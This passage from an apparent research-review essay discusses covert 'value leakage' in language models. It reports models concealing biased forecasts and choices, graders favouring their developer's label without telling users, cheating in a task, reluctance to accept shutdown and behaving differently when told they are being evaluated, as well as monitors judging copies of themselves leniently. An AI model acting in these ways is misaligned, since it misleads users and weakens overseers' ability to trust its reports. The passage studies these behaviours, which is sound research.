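Nobody seems to have told a model directly that its aim was already served, but some of these versions come close. In five of them, the money went to one of two well-known charities, so either outcome would satisfy a general wish to do good. The bias disappeared in three of these pairs. In the other two, only the Claude models showed a bias, preferring Doctors Without Borders to Greenpeace and UNICEF to the Red Cross. These results fit an aim better than a habit of giving high or low estimates. A wish to avoid anything labelled "bad" would also fit, although some bias remained when the bet mentioned no bad cause.

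The original prompt already asked for the most accurate estimate, and clarifying the instructions further had mixed effects. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" reduced the bias in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7. The long system prompt that Anthropic uses in its chat product cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but did not consistently make the models more open about the remaining bias.

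Betley and colleagues used a different task to test whether bias comes from a lack of skill. They asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities, which language models do badly without help. GPT-5.5 tended to choose the activities it had rated more highly, with a correlation of 0.82. Giving it a clock, whose digits can serve as random numbers, reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which digits would select which activity. With a coin-flip tool, where the rule for choosing is obvious, the correlation fell to 0.14. Because much of the bias remained when the model had the clock, an inability to be random can't account for all of it. The model might have been choosing what was best for the user. Its own stated preferences usually predicted its choices better than its ratings of the user's welfare did, but the two sets of ratings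 were too similar to rule this explanation out.

The favourable treatment of a model's own developer is more ambiguous. All three Claude models in the test gave a lower chance of the AI bubble popping when the user planned to invest in Anthropic. This may partly be a test artefact, because the question could be interpreted as being about Anthropic. In a second test, a company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet, and the question was whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Opus 4.7 still gave a probability about 3 points higher when the tag named Anthropic. For Opus 4.6, the difference was much smaller and came almost entirely from one of three wordings, so an artefact remains a good explanation for that model.

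The answers about being switched off are the least useful for telling a generalisation failure from misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown less often as it reasoned for longer, but the experiment varied the reasoning budget and not what the model stood to lose. A further test could tell the model that a copy of it would keep running. This should make it more willing to accept shutdown if it wanted to continue, but should matter less if it was only choosing the option that best matched its introspective writing. Without such a test, the answers could reflect an aim to keep running, a habit of writing or a quirk of the answer options.

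### Whether covert leakage is misalignment

Value leakage is covert if a reader who believes what the model writes would think the answer was unbiased. Betley and colleagues regard this as misalignment because users would not want such an answer and will probably be misled by it. Their argument does not require the model to intend to bias the answer or mislead users.

One test shows why a model's intention may not matter to the user. A user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's responses cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting. When Anthropic was the current employer, 15% did. A reading list might look reasonable with or without that paper, so the user would have no way to detect the difference. Fable 5 did mention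 a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its responses when Anthropic made the offer, but most other models almost never did.

Betley and colleagues accept that unintended generalisation may be part of the cause. Developers train assistants to put some values ahead of a user's instructions, for instance by refusing harmful requests, and assistants may then do the same in cases where it only distorts the answer. But Betley and colleagues argue that this would explain the leakage and not the concealment, since a model could steer a user away from a nightclub and still say it was doing so because of the cost and the hangover.

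The concealment might also be innocent, since a model may try to be accurate, fail, and be unable to tell that it has failed. This explanation is less plausible in the random-choice task, where the reasoning sometimes shows a deliberate choice that the answer presents as random. Training may also have punished admissions of bias, which would teach a model to leave them out.

This use of "misalignment" is arguably too broad. Many people take the word to mean that a system has the wrong aims, and a model that sincerely tries to be accurate does not obviously have them. The evidence for the aims is also partly circular, because in the tests about developers, the researchers infer that a model favours its company from the same answers that this preference is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that they might attribute values to a model by mistake.

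Their definition requires the model's values to influence the answer, so it would exclude position bias and the Weather Channel's software. It seems reasonable to call a covertly biased answer misaligned behaviour, since the user asked for accuracy and couldn't tell that they got something else. Saying that the model has misaligned aims is a further claim. Someone predicting how the model would use more power needs evidence for that claim, but someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast does not.

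### Graders, forecasters and monitors

Organisations that use models to check or advise on something face much the same problem whatever caused the bias. Averaging many forecasts from one model doesn't remove a bias they share. In the question about the AI bubble, naming Anthropic instead of another company lowered the forecast by 6.5 points in Opus 4.7, 3.2 in Opus 4.8 and 2.3 in Opus 4.6. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still leave a shift of 4 points. Adding models from another developer would reduce the shift only if they weren't biased in the same direction.

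Majority voting has the same weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues found that wrong answers dominated on the versions of the sibling problem where models had low accuracy, so a majority vote would not correct those answers.

A small bias can also decide a close contest between products. If two systems are equally good and a grader prefers one 53% of the time, that system will win a majority of 1,000 independent comparisons about 97% of the time. The result would look decisive, even though the grader's preference would be barely noticeable in any single comparison.

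Betley and colleagues tested coding agents as graders by giving them four answers to each question, all from the same model but labelled as coming from different ones. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, where an unbiased grader would choose each 25% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured its own company's label on a set of general questions but not on the proofs. In the evaluated runs, neither agent ever told the user that it had used the labels. Asking for a fair assessment removed the bias on the general questions in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both, so hiding irrelevant information is safer than asking a grader to ignore it.

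Hiding a label won't help when the bias depends on the content. A monitor may judge a copy of itself too leniently because the two share a blind spot, even if it isn't told whose work it is checking. Using a model from another developer lowers this risk, and comparing both models' judgements with human ones on a sample would show whether they err in the same direction. Testers should also avoid telling the model that it is being tested. When the prompt was labelled as part of an evaluation, the bias in the bets fell in almost every model and nearly vanished in Opus 4.7.

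Training the bias away may be difficult because no single answer shows it. If Claude forecasts a 30% chance that the bubble will pop, a grader can't tell whether the company's name changed the number. The grader would have to compare many answers to both versions of the prompt, and even then would not know the true probability.

### What does not follow about long-term goals

None of these results shows that a model has a goal it would pursue across many situations. Betley and colleagues explicitly don't claim this about the values they infer. They also checked whether value leakage leads current models to sandbag on tests of dangerous capabilities, and found no such effect.

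The same model can behave very differently even when nothing in the scenario changes. In the secret-number task, Kimi K2 Thinking's runs split early into two groups. The model cheated about 80% of the time in one group and almost never in the other, so saying that it "wants to cheat" would describe the second group badly. Which group a run fell into seemed to depend largely on whether its opening paragraphs discussed the rules and the grading or went straight to the problem.

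A score of zero also does not show that a model has no such goals, since it may act on them only when more is at stake. Better evidence of a lasting goal would be a bias towards the same outcome in tasks that otherwise have little in common. The bias would also persist when the instructions are clear and stop once the model believes the outcome is assured.
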